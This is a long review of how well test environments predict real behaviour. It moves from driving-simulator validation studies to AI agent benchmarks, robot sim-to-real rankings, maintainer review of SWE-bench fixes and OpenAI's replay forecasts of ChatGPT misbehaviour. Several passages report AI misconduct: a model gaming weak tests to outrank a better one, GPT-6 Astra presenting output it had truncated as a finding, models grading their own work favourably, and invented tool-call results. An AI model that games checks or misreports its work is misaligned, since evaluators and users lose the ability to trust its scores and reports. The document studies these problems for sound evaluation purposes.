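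Knapper and colleagues list 16 earlier studies of speed. Eleven showed relative validity, four did not, and one is unclear. Two of the four failures involved driving at night. At most three studies showed absolute validity, one of them only on part of its route. People drove faster in the simulator than on the road in some studies and slower in others, so a correction in one direction would not have worked for all of them.

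The offset between simulator and road can be large for safety-related errors. *Comparing Truck Driving Performance in a Simulator and Instrumented Vehicle* reports that truck drivers left their lane 0.48 times a minute in the simulator and 0.19 times on the road. A haulage company with a limit of 0.3 departures a minute would reject the average driver if it tested in the simulator but accept the same driver if it tested on the road.

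### Five simulators and a motorway

The study by Klüver and colleagues covers offsets and interactions in the most detail, because it compared five simulators with one real road. The 310 participants were mostly employees of the carmaker Daimler, and their average age was 50. About 50 of them drove a Mercedes S-Class on a motorway near Stuttgart, and a group of similar size drove in each simulator. Everyone followed a car travelling at 90 km/h and tried to stay 50 metres behind it.

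While driving, participants tuned a radio, called someone from the phone's contact list, selected a destination from a menu, typed in an address and used a prototype function that Daimler kept confidential. Each person did four versions of each task, in random order. The researchers recorded how much the car weaved in its lane, how much the time gap to the car in front varied, and how long each task took.

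Two of the simulators were versions of one machine, a dome that moved along a 12.5-metre rail. When the cabin faced across the rail, drivers felt more of the car's sideways motion, and when it faced along the rail, they felt slightly more of its acceleration and braking. The other three did not move. Two had a complete car in front of a screen, and the third had only a seat, a dashboard and three flat displays.

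The table shows how far each simulator's results were from those on the motorway. The first two columns of figures were calculated from the coefficients of the published regression. The last two give the shares of variation in weaving that came from the offset and from the interaction between simulator and task.

| Simulator | Weaving, compared with the road | Variation in time gap, compared with the road | Offset's share of variation in weaving | Interaction's share |
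|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving, cabin across the rail | −10% | +53% | 13% | 0.7% |
| Moving, cabin along the rail | +10% | +47% | 10% | 0.3% |
| Fixed, full car, 220° view | +30% | +95% | 46% | 2.0% |
| Fixed, full car, 82° view | +44% | +114% | 64% | 0.1% |
| Fixed, seat and dashboard, 83° view | +36% | +83% | 56% | 0.1% |

The fixed simulators greatly misstated how much drivers weaved overall, but the relative differences between tasks were nearly the same as on the road. On the motorway, drivers weaved about 30% more when typing an address or using the prototype than during the other three tasks. In both moving simulators and both fixed simulators with a full car, the figure was between 30% and 32%. The relative distraction of these two tasks could therefore be estimated nearly correctly even from a simulator in which drivers weaved 44% too much.

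The simulators were less reliable at ranking tasks that caused similar amounts of weaving on the road. On the motorway, typing an address caused about 2% more weaving than using the prototype, but in the fixed simulator with the wide view it caused about 4% less. Differences this small could easily be noise, so an engineer would do better to treat the two tasks as tied.

The results for the time gap were less consistent. The phone call disturbed it least on the motorway, but tuning the radio disturbed it least in the two moving simulators and the fixed simulator with the wide view. Klüver and colleagues still concluded that every simulator had relative validity for every measure, because the interactions accounted for at most 3% of the variation. That fairly summarises the overall pattern, but an interaction that is small overall can still reverse the order of two tasks.

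Part of the offset in the time gap may have come from how the simulated traffic behaved rather than from the simulators' screens or motors. On the real motorway, other cars could cut in front of the driver, but the researchers had programmed the simulated cars never to do this. Drivers kept a shorter gap on the motorway, and Klüver and colleagues suggest that drivers did so to stop others from cutting in, which would also have kept the gap steadier.

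The fixed simulators were much less reliable for comparing groups of drivers. On the motorway and in the moving simulators, age and gender made little or no difference. In the fixed simulators, older drivers controlled the car worse than younger ones, and older women did worst. A researcher using only a fixed simulator could have concluded that phone calls and address entry are especially dangerous for older women, which the motorway data did not support.

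Reed and Green had found the same pattern in 1999 with drivers over 60 and drivers in their twenties, but only when they did a second task while driving. This fits one explanation that Klüver and colleagues consider. Drivers who look away from the road in a real car can still feel it drifting, but in a fixed simulator they get no information about drift, and older people may find it harder to compensate. This does not explain the difference between men and women, which Klüver and colleagues suggest comes from experience with computers.

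Drivers also improved with practice in the two fixed simulators with a full car, weaving less by the end of the session than at the start, but drivers on the motorway did not improve significantly. A fixed simulator would therefore give a different offset after five minutes than after half an hour.

### How often simulators pass

Mullen and colleagues reviewed 33 validation studies in 2011. Groeger and Murphy report that only six of them showed absolute validity, three for speed and one each for physiological responses, hazard ratings and brake reaction time. Most of the 33 showed relative validity for at least one measure. Mullen and colleagues concluded that simulators don't exactly reproduce behaviour on the road, but approximate it closely enough for most research, training and assessment.

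Even six may be too many, because "absolute validity" here meant only that the researchers had found no statistically significant difference.

*Systematic review of driving simulator validation studies* (Wynne, Beanland and Salmon, 2019) found 44 studies that directly compared driving in a simulator with driving on a road. About half showed absolute or relative validity, and a third showed neither. The true success rate may be lower, because many validation studies come from laboratories that own the simulators and have more reason to publish successes than failures.

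The two reviews may be compatible, because Mullen and colleagues credited simulators with relative validity on particular aspects of driving, while Wynne and colleagues also covered broad measures such as overall performance and the number of errors. But anyone who cites Mullen and colleagues to show that relative validity is normal should also mention Wynne and colleagues.

Himmels, Parduzi and colleagues (2023) observe in *Towards a Common Understanding of Driving Simulator Validity* that, after four decades of publications, researchers still do not agree on when to call a simulator valid. New studies still give mixed results within a single experiment. Wei (2025) compared drivers' ratings of lane-keeping assistance in a simulator and in a real car. Most ratings matched in absolute terms, but ratings of how strongly one system intervened differed significantly and had only relative validity.

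Caffò, Tinella and colleagues (2020), in *The Drives for Driving Simulation*, reviewed existing reviews and found substantial agreement that simulators are valid for assessing fitness to drive. They also noted a lack of studies on whether simulator performance predicts collisions. Most validation studies use speed, lane position or an examiner's marks as the criterion, although licensing authorities mainly want to know who will crash.

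### Whether more realism helps

There is some evidence that more realistic simulators produce more realistic driving, which might let a laboratory skip validation. The U.S. Department of Transportation compared four simulators that varied widely in cost and found that those with high physical fidelity also produced realistic behaviour, and were likely to give good estimates of average speed at roundabouts and similar sites. In Klüver and colleagues' study, drivers in the moving simulators behaved clearly more like drivers on the road than those in the fixed simulators did.

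Wynne and colleagues found no simple relationship between fidelity and validity across their 44 studies. In some studies, behaviour in a simpler simulator was closer to real driving. Klüver and colleagues' cheapest simulator, which had only a seat and a dashboard, produced weaving and time gaps closer to those on the road than a simulator with a complete S-Class and a similar field of view. Its time gaps were also more realistic than those in a simulator with a complete S-Class and a 220° screen. In a study by Santos and colleagues, listed by Knapper and colleagues, people drove at realistic speeds in a simple simulator and too slowly in an advanced one.

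A simulator with stronger motion can match real driving less closely. When the cabin of Klüver and colleagues' moving simulator was set across its rail, the simulator reproduced 70% of the car's sideways motion, and drivers held their lane better than on the motorway. With the cabin along the rail, it reproduced only 30%, and lane-keeping did not differ significantly from the motorway. They suggest that the stronger motion may have exaggerated the motion cues, although the simpler traffic in the simulator might also explain the steadier driving.

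Simulator motion made hardly any difference for racing drivers. *Validity quantification of driver in the loop simulation* scores how closely professionals' behaviour in a simulator matches their behaviour on a track. The scores were between 40% and 59%, and switching on the motion system brought behaviour only 1.3 to 3.3% closer to that on the track.

It is more useful to ask which features of the real environment a particular behaviour depends on. In their 2024 work on practical considerations, Himmels and colleagues describe an experiment with three types of display. The display changed how people drove as they approached a speed-limit sign, but made no significant difference as they approached a stop sign. The researchers explain that drivers don't decide when to brake for a stop sign mainly by whether they can read it. A laboratory would therefore need sharper screens to study responses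 to speed-limit signs, but not to stop signs.

This also explains why motion was so valuable in Klüver and colleagues' study. Their drivers kept looking away from the road, and while they did, they could tell that the car was drifting only by feeling it move. Motion equipment might add little to a study of drivers who watch the road throughout.

### Comparing individual drivers

The studies so far mostly compared group averages between conditions. Groeger and Murphy tested whether a simulator can also be used to tell good drivers from bad ones. Thirty young, licensed drivers in Ireland each drove for about half an hour in two simulators (a full-sized car surrounded by screens and a desktop version) and on real roads. Both simulators ran the same software and the same seven scenarios, including following a car, changing lanes and reacting to a pedestrian who stepped into the road. On the real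 drive, an experienced examiner recorded errors using the rules of the Irish driving test.

Results from the two simulators were similar. Drivers who scored well overall in one tended to score well in the other, with a correlation of 0.63. For driving round bends, the correlation was 0.94. Average scores did not differ significantly between the simulators in any of the seven scenarios, although some individual measures did. For example, people took 3.2 seconds to change lanes in the desktop simulator and 3.9 seconds in the car simulator.

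Neither simulator's overall score predicted how many errors the examiner counted on the road. The correlation was 0.05 for the desktop simulator and 0.11 for the full-sized car. Eleven drivers made at least one error dangerous enough to fail the road test, and their simulator scores did not differ significantly from those of the other drivers.

These correlations are imprecise because the study had only 30 people. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.11 runs from about −0.26 to 0.45, which is consistent with a moderate relationship but not with one strong enough to let an examiner replace the road test with the simulator.

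A second objection is that the comparison was unfair, because the simulators recorded reaction times and steering while the examiner recorded mistakes. Groeger and Murphy accept that an examiner's judgements are less precise and more subjective than simulator measurements. However, the examiner was consistent across drivers, since average error counts for the first half of the drivers correlated at 0.94 with those for the second half. A driver with quick reactions may also forget to check the mirrors, and a simulator score based on reaction time would not show this.

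Costello, Barco and colleagues (2024), in *Older adult driving performance assessed under simulated and on-road conditions*, addressed this objection by scoring both drives with the same error-recording system. They tested 61 people aged 66 to 92 and still found only modest agreement between the two drives. Some of the same abilities mattered in both settings, including how much a person can take in at a glance. But the simulator was partly measuring a different skill, since physical mobility and spatial reasoning helped to explain performance only in the simulator, while age and sensorimotor processing helped to explain it only on the road.

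The correlation of 0.72 that Lee and colleagues found among 129 older drivers is much higher. The range of ability in the sample may explain part of the difference, because it is easier to rank a group that includes both excellent and very poor drivers.

Groeger and Murphy's result also suggests that when two sandboxes rank models in the same order, the ranking may still not hold in deployment. The two simulators agreed because they shared software and scenarios that real driving does not. Two sandboxes that use the same simulated customers or the same style of task can agree for the same reason, so a developer without deployment data can't confirm one sandbox's ranking just by building a second.

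### From drivers to AI models

The most useful lesson for AI evaluation is that a simulator has to be validated separately for each measure and purpose. Caffò and colleagues note that evidence for a measure's validity in one simulator does not show that other measures are valid there, or that the same measure is valid elsewhere. Himmels and colleagues add that applying a validation result to another use, simulator or measure increases uncertainty and can make the results less credible. If the retailer checks its sandbox against real conversations and finds that the sandbox predicts forbidden refunds, it has learned little about whether the sandbox predicts rude replies or wrong delivery dates. A claim that a sandbox has been validated is therefore incomplete unless it names the measure and the purpose.

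The results on fidelity suggest that the retailer should first find out which features of its sandbox change the agent's behaviour, by altering them one at a time, and then spend money on making those features realistic. It could fill the copied shop with thousands of realistic product descriptions and still get the wrong refund rate, if that rate depends on how long an angry customer keeps arguing.

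The absence of real consequences may matter most when measuring propensity. The simulator near Rome reproduced real speeds where the road constrained drivers, but not where they were free to choose their speed. By analogy, a sandbox may be better at predicting whether an agent can find an order in a database than whether it will bend a rule to please a customer. The analogy is loose, because an agent has no body to injure and may not respond to consequences as a driver does. Drivers also choose their routes freely, yet their route choices in simulators matched those on real roads well, perhaps because a slow route takes up their time in a simulator too.

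Validation is harder for models than for drivers, mainly because researchers can sample many drivers from a population. Differences in how people react to a simulator largely average out, and the researcher usually cares only about the average. A developer usually cares about one particular model and has few others to learn from.

Suppose moving from test to reality shifts each subject's error rate by a different amount, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With 50 drivers, a researcher can estimate the average shift to within about ±1.4 points. With five models, a developer can predict a sixth model's shift only to within about ±15 points, even if it has measured the first five perfectly. This assumes that the sixth model comes from the same population as the others, but a new training method may produce a model unlike any of them. Models from one company may also share training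 data and methods, so five of them may provide less information than five unrelated ones.

Much of the favourable driving evidence shows that simulators preserve differences between tasks for the average driver. The closest equivalent in AI evaluation is comparing two sets of instructions across many models. Developers often want to compare two models, which is more like comparing two drivers, and the evidence that simulators support that comparison is much weaker.

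Frequent changes to agents also make it hard to explain why the offset has changed. TNO's three lane-keeping results came from changes to the simulator, while the drivers were similar throughout. With agents, the model, the scaffold and the sandbox may all change within a year. A developer that then finds a different offset will not know which change caused it unless it has kept an old model and an old sandbox for comparison.

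The developer can easily run the same model many times in both settings, whereas Klüver and colleagues and Fildes and colleagues had to compare different groups of people. With enough runs, the sampling error within each model becomes very small. But repeating the tests doesn't increase the number of models, so it doesn't narrow the ±15 points in the example.

Finally, a model may have practised on tasks very like the test, which few drivers in simulator studies have done. Most of Klüver and colleagues' participants had no experience of simulators. Developers often train agents in artificial environments with invented databases and simulated users, and public test tasks can end up in training data. A model trained this way may follow refund rules better in a sandbox than in a real shop. If every model had the same amount of practice, the result would be an offset, and comparisons between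 models would still be valid. But companies train their models differently and seldom publish the details, so when a retailer compares two suppliers' models, a difference in their scores may reflect how much each model has practised.

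## Whether agents' rankings and success rates hold outside the test

There is better evidence that tests can rank agents by success rate than the driving research on comparing individual drivers would suggest. In most studies that measured the same agents twice, their ranking largely held but their success rates shifted, often by 10 percentage points or more. However, most of these studies compare one test with another. There is less evidence from physical robots, and very little from people deciding whether to accept an agent's work.

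### Predicting a benchmark from part of it

Researchers usually compare agents on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a standard scoring method. Because agents are expensive to test, Ndzomga examined whether running fewer tasks would give the same ranking. A run costs a median of $163 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, and as much as $2,829 on GAIA, a general-assistant benchmark. Ndzomga collected results from eight benchmarks, covering more than 70 model configurations in 33 scaffolds, and used agents' results on some of the tasks to predict their scores on the full set.

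To keep the test fair, Ndzomga chose the tasks using data from some agents and predicted the scores of others. The easiest version left out one agent at a time. Harder versions left out a random fifth of the agents or every agent with a particular scaffold, or predicted each new agent's scores only from earlier agents. With the best method of choosing tasks, the rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) stayed between 0.90 and 0.96 in every version. R², which measures how closely predicted scores match actual ones, was 0.90 with one agent left out, 0.65 with a whole scaffold left out and 0.54 with a random fifth left out. Some of the fall to 0.54 may be noise, since one benchmark had only 13 agents, so a fifth was just two or three.

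Scaffolds help explain why the predictions got the agents' order mostly right but their scores wrong. If a scaffold retries failed commands, every model in it will pass more of the tasks where retrying helps. A formula fitted to other scaffolds will then predict the wrong scores, but the errors will be similar for all of these models, so their predicted order will change little. On Online Mind2Web, a set of web-browsing tasks, score predictions for an unfamiliar scaffold were worse than guessing the average every time, yet the rank correlation ρ stayed above 0.90.

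These results compare tests with other tests, so they don't directly measure behaviour in deployment. The range of 0.90 to 0.96 also overstates the typical result, because it comes from whichever selection method did best. The average across methods was between 0.85 and 0.91 in the three versions that left one agent out or predicted new agents from old ones. A bigger problem is that the selected tasks also count towards the full score. Even if results on different tasks were unrelated, scores on a random half of the tasks would correlate at about 0.71 with scores on the whole benchmark, because those tasks make up half of it.

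Ndzomga's data do allow a rough estimate of how well a benchmark would agree with a fresh set of tasks of the same kind. The average correlation between two tasks, r, ranges from 0.03 on Mind2Web to 0.30 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The Spearman–Brown formula, from psychological testing, gives the expected correlation between two separate tests of k tasks each:

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

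The predicted correlation between agents' scores on the existing tasks and their scores on an equal number of new tasks of the same kind is 0.97 for Terminal-Bench, which has 89 tasks. It is 0.81 for the airline half of τ-bench, which has 50 tasks and an average correlation between tasks (r) of 0.08. Replacing the airline tasks with 50 new ones could therefore noticeably change the order of the leaderboard.

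### Fresh tasks and other benchmarks

Image recognition provides an older check with new test items. Researchers had compared image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, for most of a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the classifiers largely held, and gains on the old photographs went with slightly larger gains on the new ones. They concluded that the new photographs were a little harder and that years of reusing the old ones had not distorted the comparison.

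The agreement was weaker in a recent contest for agents that do industrial maintenance work, such as diagnosing faults in chillers and pumps. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) compares the contest's public leaderboard with a hidden evaluation, but covers only a few of the 149 teams the contest attracted. Among 20 teams on the planning track, the rank correlation was 0.69, and hidden scores averaged 11.3 points below public ones. Among 13 teams on the execution track, the correlation was −0.13.

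Thirteen teams are too few to show that the ranking predicts nothing. The 95% interval for the correlation of −0.13 runs from about −0.64 to 0.45, and Patel and colleagues call the result only suggestive. The planning result is firmer, and it looks like a weaker version of the ImageNet one, with a similar drop in scores and an order that partly held. (Patel and colleagues cite the ImageNet study as evidence that rankings fall under modest changes, but it mainly found a fall in accuracy.) One likely reason the order held less well is that the planning teams were closer in score. The 20 teams had only eight different public scores among them, while the ImageNet classifiers included both old and new designs of very different quality.

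Patel and colleagues suggest treating a correlation below 0.85 as evidence that a ranking does not transfer. A fixed threshold is risky because a short benchmark can fall below it even when the kind of task stays the same, as with the estimate of 0.81 for τ-bench's airline tasks. A better standard would be the agreement between two halves of the same test, which Harms used to judge whether speed and lane position carried over from a driving simulator to the road.

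Agreement between different benchmarks varies much more. Patel and colleagues cite an analysis of six agent benchmarks in which rank correlations between pairs ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. The order of the leading models can also depend on the subject. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on this index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. A company that used the overall index to choose a programming agent would pick the wrong model, although gaps of two or three points are small enough that either order could change.

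Patel and colleagues also propose checks that need no deployment data. A developer could rank agents on chiller tasks and see whether the ranking holds for hydraulic pumps. The developer could also reword the tasks, rename the equipment and add irrelevant details; an agent that really solves the task should do equally well on the altered version. Patel and colleagues have not yet run these checks, and passing them would show only that a ranking is not tied to particular wording or equipment.

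### Simulated and physical robots

Robotics has the best paired data, because a researcher can run the same control program in a simulator and on a physical robot, with the same objects in the same places, and count successes in both. It would be much harder to test an AI agent that handles refunds on the same angry customer in a sandbox and in a real shop.

Robotics researchers often report the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which *SimFoundry* uses alongside correlation. A control program's maximum rank violation is the largest gap in real-world success rate between it and any other program that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, or zero if there are none. The MMRV is the average of these violations over all the programs.

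Suppose three programs really succeed in 60%, 50% and 48% of attempts. If the simulator swaps the second and third in its ranking, the gaps recorded for the three programs are 0, 2 and 2 points, and the MMRV is 0.013. If it swaps the first and second, the gaps are 10, 10 and 0, and the MMRV is 0.067. Kendall's τ is 0.33 in both cases, although choosing the wrong program from the swapped pair lowers a user's success rate by five times as much in the second case. A weakness of the MMRV is that it is always small when the programs have similar real success rates. If they all really succeed between 48% and 51% of the time, the MMRV can't exceed 0.03, even if the simulator is useless.

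The MMRV doesn't measure how far simulated success rates are from real ones, so *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), a paper on surgical robots, adds the mean bias error, which is the average of simulated minus real success rates. Overestimates and underestimates cancel out, so a value near zero doesn't show that the simulator is right about any particular program.

*DREAM* (2026) reports a clear case of relative validity without absolute validity. It tested three control programs on a robot and in a simulation reconstructed from the real scene, on two tasks: putting a block in a bowl and packing fruit. The simulation ranked the programs correctly on both tasks, which would happen about 1 time in 36 if its rankings were random. But simulated success rates were 7 to 14 points below real ones, except for one program on the fruit task, whose two rates matched near zero. A program that rarely succeeds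 on the robot has little room to do worse in simulation. A factory could rely on the simulation to choose among these programs, but if it required 80% success in simulation, it might reject a program that achieves 85% on the real robot.

*RoboWorld* (2026) tests robot-control programs in a learned simulator, a neural network that generates what the robot would see as it moves. It reports a rank correlation of 0.97 between the simulator's results for eight programs and a leaderboard of their real-world results, a tougher test than comparing three programs. The correlation rose as the researchers added trials covering more settings and tasks, so a lower correlation from a short test might reflect too few trials rather than a bad simulator.

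Simulators can also track one program as it changes. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025), a program that packed toys did best after 5,000 rounds of training and much worse after 7,000, both in simulation and on the robot. A developer using only the simulation would have stopped training at the right point. This is closer to comparing tasks than to comparing drivers, since successive versions of one program share most of their quirks.

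The people who built the simulators produced all three of these favourable results. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three existing simulators and reports lower figures. The researchers ran five control programs on up to nine tabletop tasks, such as picking up a banana and putting it in a box. They changed the appearance of the scene, the layout, the wording of the instructions or the objects, and for each kind of change calculated the rank correlation between results in the simulator and on a physical robot.

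| Simulator | Appearance | Layout | Wording | New objects | Average correlation | Average MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.030 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.575 | 0.060 |
| SIMPLER | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | not available | 0.40 | 0.128 |

The averages combine very different results. VLA-Arena's ranking of the programs matched the real ranking perfectly when the instructions changed, but was unrelated to it when the appearance changed.

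The simulators may be somewhat better than the table suggests, because the real results come from few attempts. The researchers made only five physical attempts for each program, task and type of change. Over nine tasks that is 45 attempts, so a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ±15 points. REALM's MMRV of 0.03 means that the largest real gap between each program and any program it was misranked against averaged only 3 points. Some of REALM's apparent mistakes could therefore be mistakes in the real ranking. The order of the simulators is also uncertain, because each correlation is based on only five programs. A simulator whose results were unrelated to the real ones would reach a correlation of 0.7 or more for any one type of change about 12% of the time.

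REALM also came closest to reproducing what made the programs fail. Both on the physical robot and in REALM, unfamiliar objects hurt performance most and changes in appearance hurt it least. In VLA-Arena, changes in layout hurt it most. Three simulators are too few to show that those with more realistic failures also give more realistic rankings, but a developer could easily check whether agents fail for the same reasons in the sandbox as in deployment. If the refund agent fails with real customers mostly because they send incomplete order numbers, but fails with sandbox customers mostly because they argue, the wrong model may score highest in the sandbox.

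When the researchers briefly trained the programs on examples from REALM, the simulator's average rank correlation with the physical robot rose from 0.70 to 0.875. The training may have removed differences in how familiar the programs were with simulated scenes. Of the three amounts the researchers tried, 10 examples per task worked best, while 20 made the pattern of failures less realistic than it was with no training. They suspect that the programs had begun to learn the simulator's peculiarities. The best of three results tends to look better than it is, so the improvement needs to be confirmed with other programs.

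### Work that people have to accept

SWE-bench Verified gives an agent a reported problem in an open-source software project and runs automated tests on the agent's fix. In a real project, a maintainer decides whether to merge the fix into the code. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI models, compares the two standards. It asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 fixes by five models, without telling them whether a person or a model had written each one.

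Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also showed them 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. After adjusting for that baseline, the models' acceptance rates averaged 24 points below their automated scores, compared with 35 points before the adjustment. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would have turned down about half of the fixes that passed the tests.

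All of this gap comes from the choice of criterion, because METR took fixes the agents had already written and changed only who judged them. A real deployment would add other differences, such as unfamiliar code and colleagues who change their minds. Some differences would help the agents, such as being able to try again and respond to comments, which METR's test didn't allow. METR thinks better instructions could prevent many of the faults, so a developer shouldn't treat 24 points as a standard correction for any score.

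The shift differed between models. By the maintainers' standards, GPT-5's code was substantially worse than Anthropic models' code. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, many fixes went from failing the tests to passing them with code too poor to merge, so the automated score improved while the acceptance rate hardly did. Across all five models, the acceptance rate rose by about 10 points a year less than the automated score. METR regards this as weak evidence because the difference shrank when METR included only the leading model of each period, and reversed in one of the three projects.

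Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results against what they would expect of an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements. The two were also close on Epoch's index, so in that round the index was a good guide to which models would do the work equally well.

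*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in the next round GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher, although the two nearly tie on the index. An employer relying on the index would have expected little difference. The size of the gap is uncertain, however, because it was measured on only 11 tasks. If the difference between the two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error is about ±13 points. The gap would then probably be real, but it could be as small as 4 points.

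A score of 65% does not mean that 65% of the work was usable. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task in the November round, and Hong and colleagues say that a person would have had to reject or revise everything in the October round. But an average score can also understate how much of a company's work models could take over. If the company drops each task once a model masters it, the average covers only the work that models can't yet do. Epoch, for example, had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first try.

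In the October round, agents did better on well-defined tasks than on open-ended ones. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment in which it limited the other models' output so tightly that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. The experiment would have received full marks on a benchmark that checked only whether it ran and produced a results table.

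Success rates for paid work can also change quickly. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture and animation, and human judges decide whether the result is at least as good as a paid professional's. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent's success rate was 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. Better scaffolds account for part of the rise. If a company had fitted a formula in 2025 to convert benchmark scores into success at freelance work, it would probably be useless a year later, even if the models' ranking had stayed the same.

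### Why rankings break

Rankings change outside a test when the test gives some agents an advantage that they lose elsewhere. Agents with similar scores are the most likely to change places.

Shortcuts can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose the tests on 10% of a benchmark's tasks are too weak to catch an incomplete fix. Model C really solves 50% of the tasks and model D 53%. When model C can't solve a task, it submits something that satisfies the weak tests, which adds 5 percentage points to its score. Model D submits honest attempts at the tasks it can't solve, and they fail. Model C ranks higher, with 55% to model D's 53%, although its users get fewer working fixes.

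A benchmark could realistically have weak tests in ten per cent of its tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. Software engineers judged 249 of its 731 public tasks to be broken. In 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, weak tests were the fault they named most often. A parallel review by AI agents under human supervision found 200 broken tasks. OpenAI has withdrawn its earlier recommendation that other developers use the benchmark.

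Most of the other broken tasks have the opposite fault. Their tests check for details that the instructions don't mention, or the instructions are misleading, so a good solution can fail. By the engineers' count, these tasks make up about 25% of the benchmark, so an agent that failed all of them could score no more than about 75%. Yet leading models reached 80.3%, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. They must have met some of the hidden requirements, whether by luck, by copying the style of the surrounding code or because the original fix was in their training data. OpenAI had already found training-data contamination in SWE-bench Verified. A model that has seen the fixes gets points that it won't get on new bugs, which gives it an advantage over models whose developers filtered the training data carefully.

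Training a model on thousands of similar tasks can also inflate its score, even if no answers leak. Hong and colleagues compare this to coaching a student for the SAT, the American college entrance test. A retailer can't tell how much of this training each model has had, so it would learn more from a small set of private tasks it wrote itself than from another public leaderboard.

A ranking also becomes unreliable when the best agents solve nearly everything. The information a task provides about agents' ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of attempts that succeed. This product is 0.25 when half the attempts succeed but only about 0.05 when 95% do. If two agents have true success rates of 95% and 97%, a 100-task test will show them tied or in the wrong order about 3 times in 10. The few tasks that still separate the leading agents are also more likely to be broken, because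 good agents already solve most of the working ones.

Ndzomga proposes keeping only the tasks solved in 30% to 70% of past attempts. This cut the number of tasks by 44 to 70% and ranked agents more reliably than choosing tasks at random. The method doesn't work for every benchmark. SciCode, a set of 65 scientific programming tasks, had only four in that range. Filtering tasks this way also makes absolute scores harder to interpret, because it leaves out the easy tasks that may make up most of an agent's real work.

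Automated graders can also favour some agents. Many benchmarks use a language model to judge success when there is no simple test for it. Patel and colleagues cite a maintenance benchmark in which such a judge's agreement with other raters was 0.61 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.74 to 0.82 between human experts. Random errors by the judge would only make the ranking less precise, but a consistent bias towards one agent can reverse it. In the November round of Epoch's study, models preferred their own output to better human work, so a judge from the same model family as one of the agents being tested may be a poor choice.

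Even an accurate grader can rank agents by something users care little about. In another study that Patel and colleagues describe, Llama-4-Maverick answered maintenance questions with two scaffolds. It scored 50 to 68% and took 9 to 20 seconds with a scaffold that searched the documents once, and scored about 90% but took around two minutes with one that could search repeatedly. The much smaller Granite-3-8B scored 60% with the second scaffold, which is within Llama-4-Maverick's range with the first, so a leaderboard that mixed scaffolds could show the two models as equals. It would also rank the slower Llama-4-Maverick setup first, which suits an engineer planning next month's repairs but not a customer waiting in a chat for a refund.

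## Forecasting misbehaviour by replaying real conversations

A company also needs to know how often an agent will misbehave. OpenAI made the most direct comparison of a misbehaviour test with later real use, checking its forecasts of how often its models would misbehave in ChatGPT against how often they did. The forecasts usually predicted the direction of large changes correctly, and most were within a factor of two of the real rate. But for GPT-5.4, the only release OpenAI forecast without knowing the outcome, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that the rates would not change.

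### How a replay works

OpenAI's method, deployment simulation, uses real conversations instead of invented ones. The retailer could apply it to a new refund agent as follows.

1. Pick customer messages at random from last month's real conversations, which an older agent handled. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new agent write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet, and add them to the list.
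4. Write fixed grading instructions for each kind, have a language model grade every reply, and use the share of bad replies as the forecast.
5. After release, grade a sample of the new agent's real replies with the same instructions and compare the two rates.

Williams and colleagues did this with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. About 700,000 came from a two-week period soon after the release of GPT-5.4. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were forbidden content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as inventing the result of a tool call.

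The same grader scores the simulated and real replies, so the comparison tests the forecast but not the grader. If the grader missed half of all lies, both measured rates would halve and the forecast would look just as accurate.

The new model also writes only one reply per conversation. The old model wrote the earlier replies, and the user never responds to the new reply. A refund agent that hints at exceptions might encourage customers to push harder, and a replay would not show this. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments but found no meaningful improvement.

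Most of this evidence comes from chat. The models could use some tools, such as a web browser, but the main study excluded OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, business accounts, and conversations with attached files. Its results therefore apply more directly to an agent that answers customers than to one that works alone for hours.

### Predicting rises and falls

Williams and colleagues compared the replay with a test that OpenAI already used in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The test uses hard prompts from real use, chosen because earlier models had misbehaved on them. It covers nine kinds of forbidden content, so there are 27 rises or falls to predict across the three changes from one release to the next.

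| Change in the real rate | Cases | Replay right | Hard prompts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 1.5 or more | 13 | 12 | 7 |
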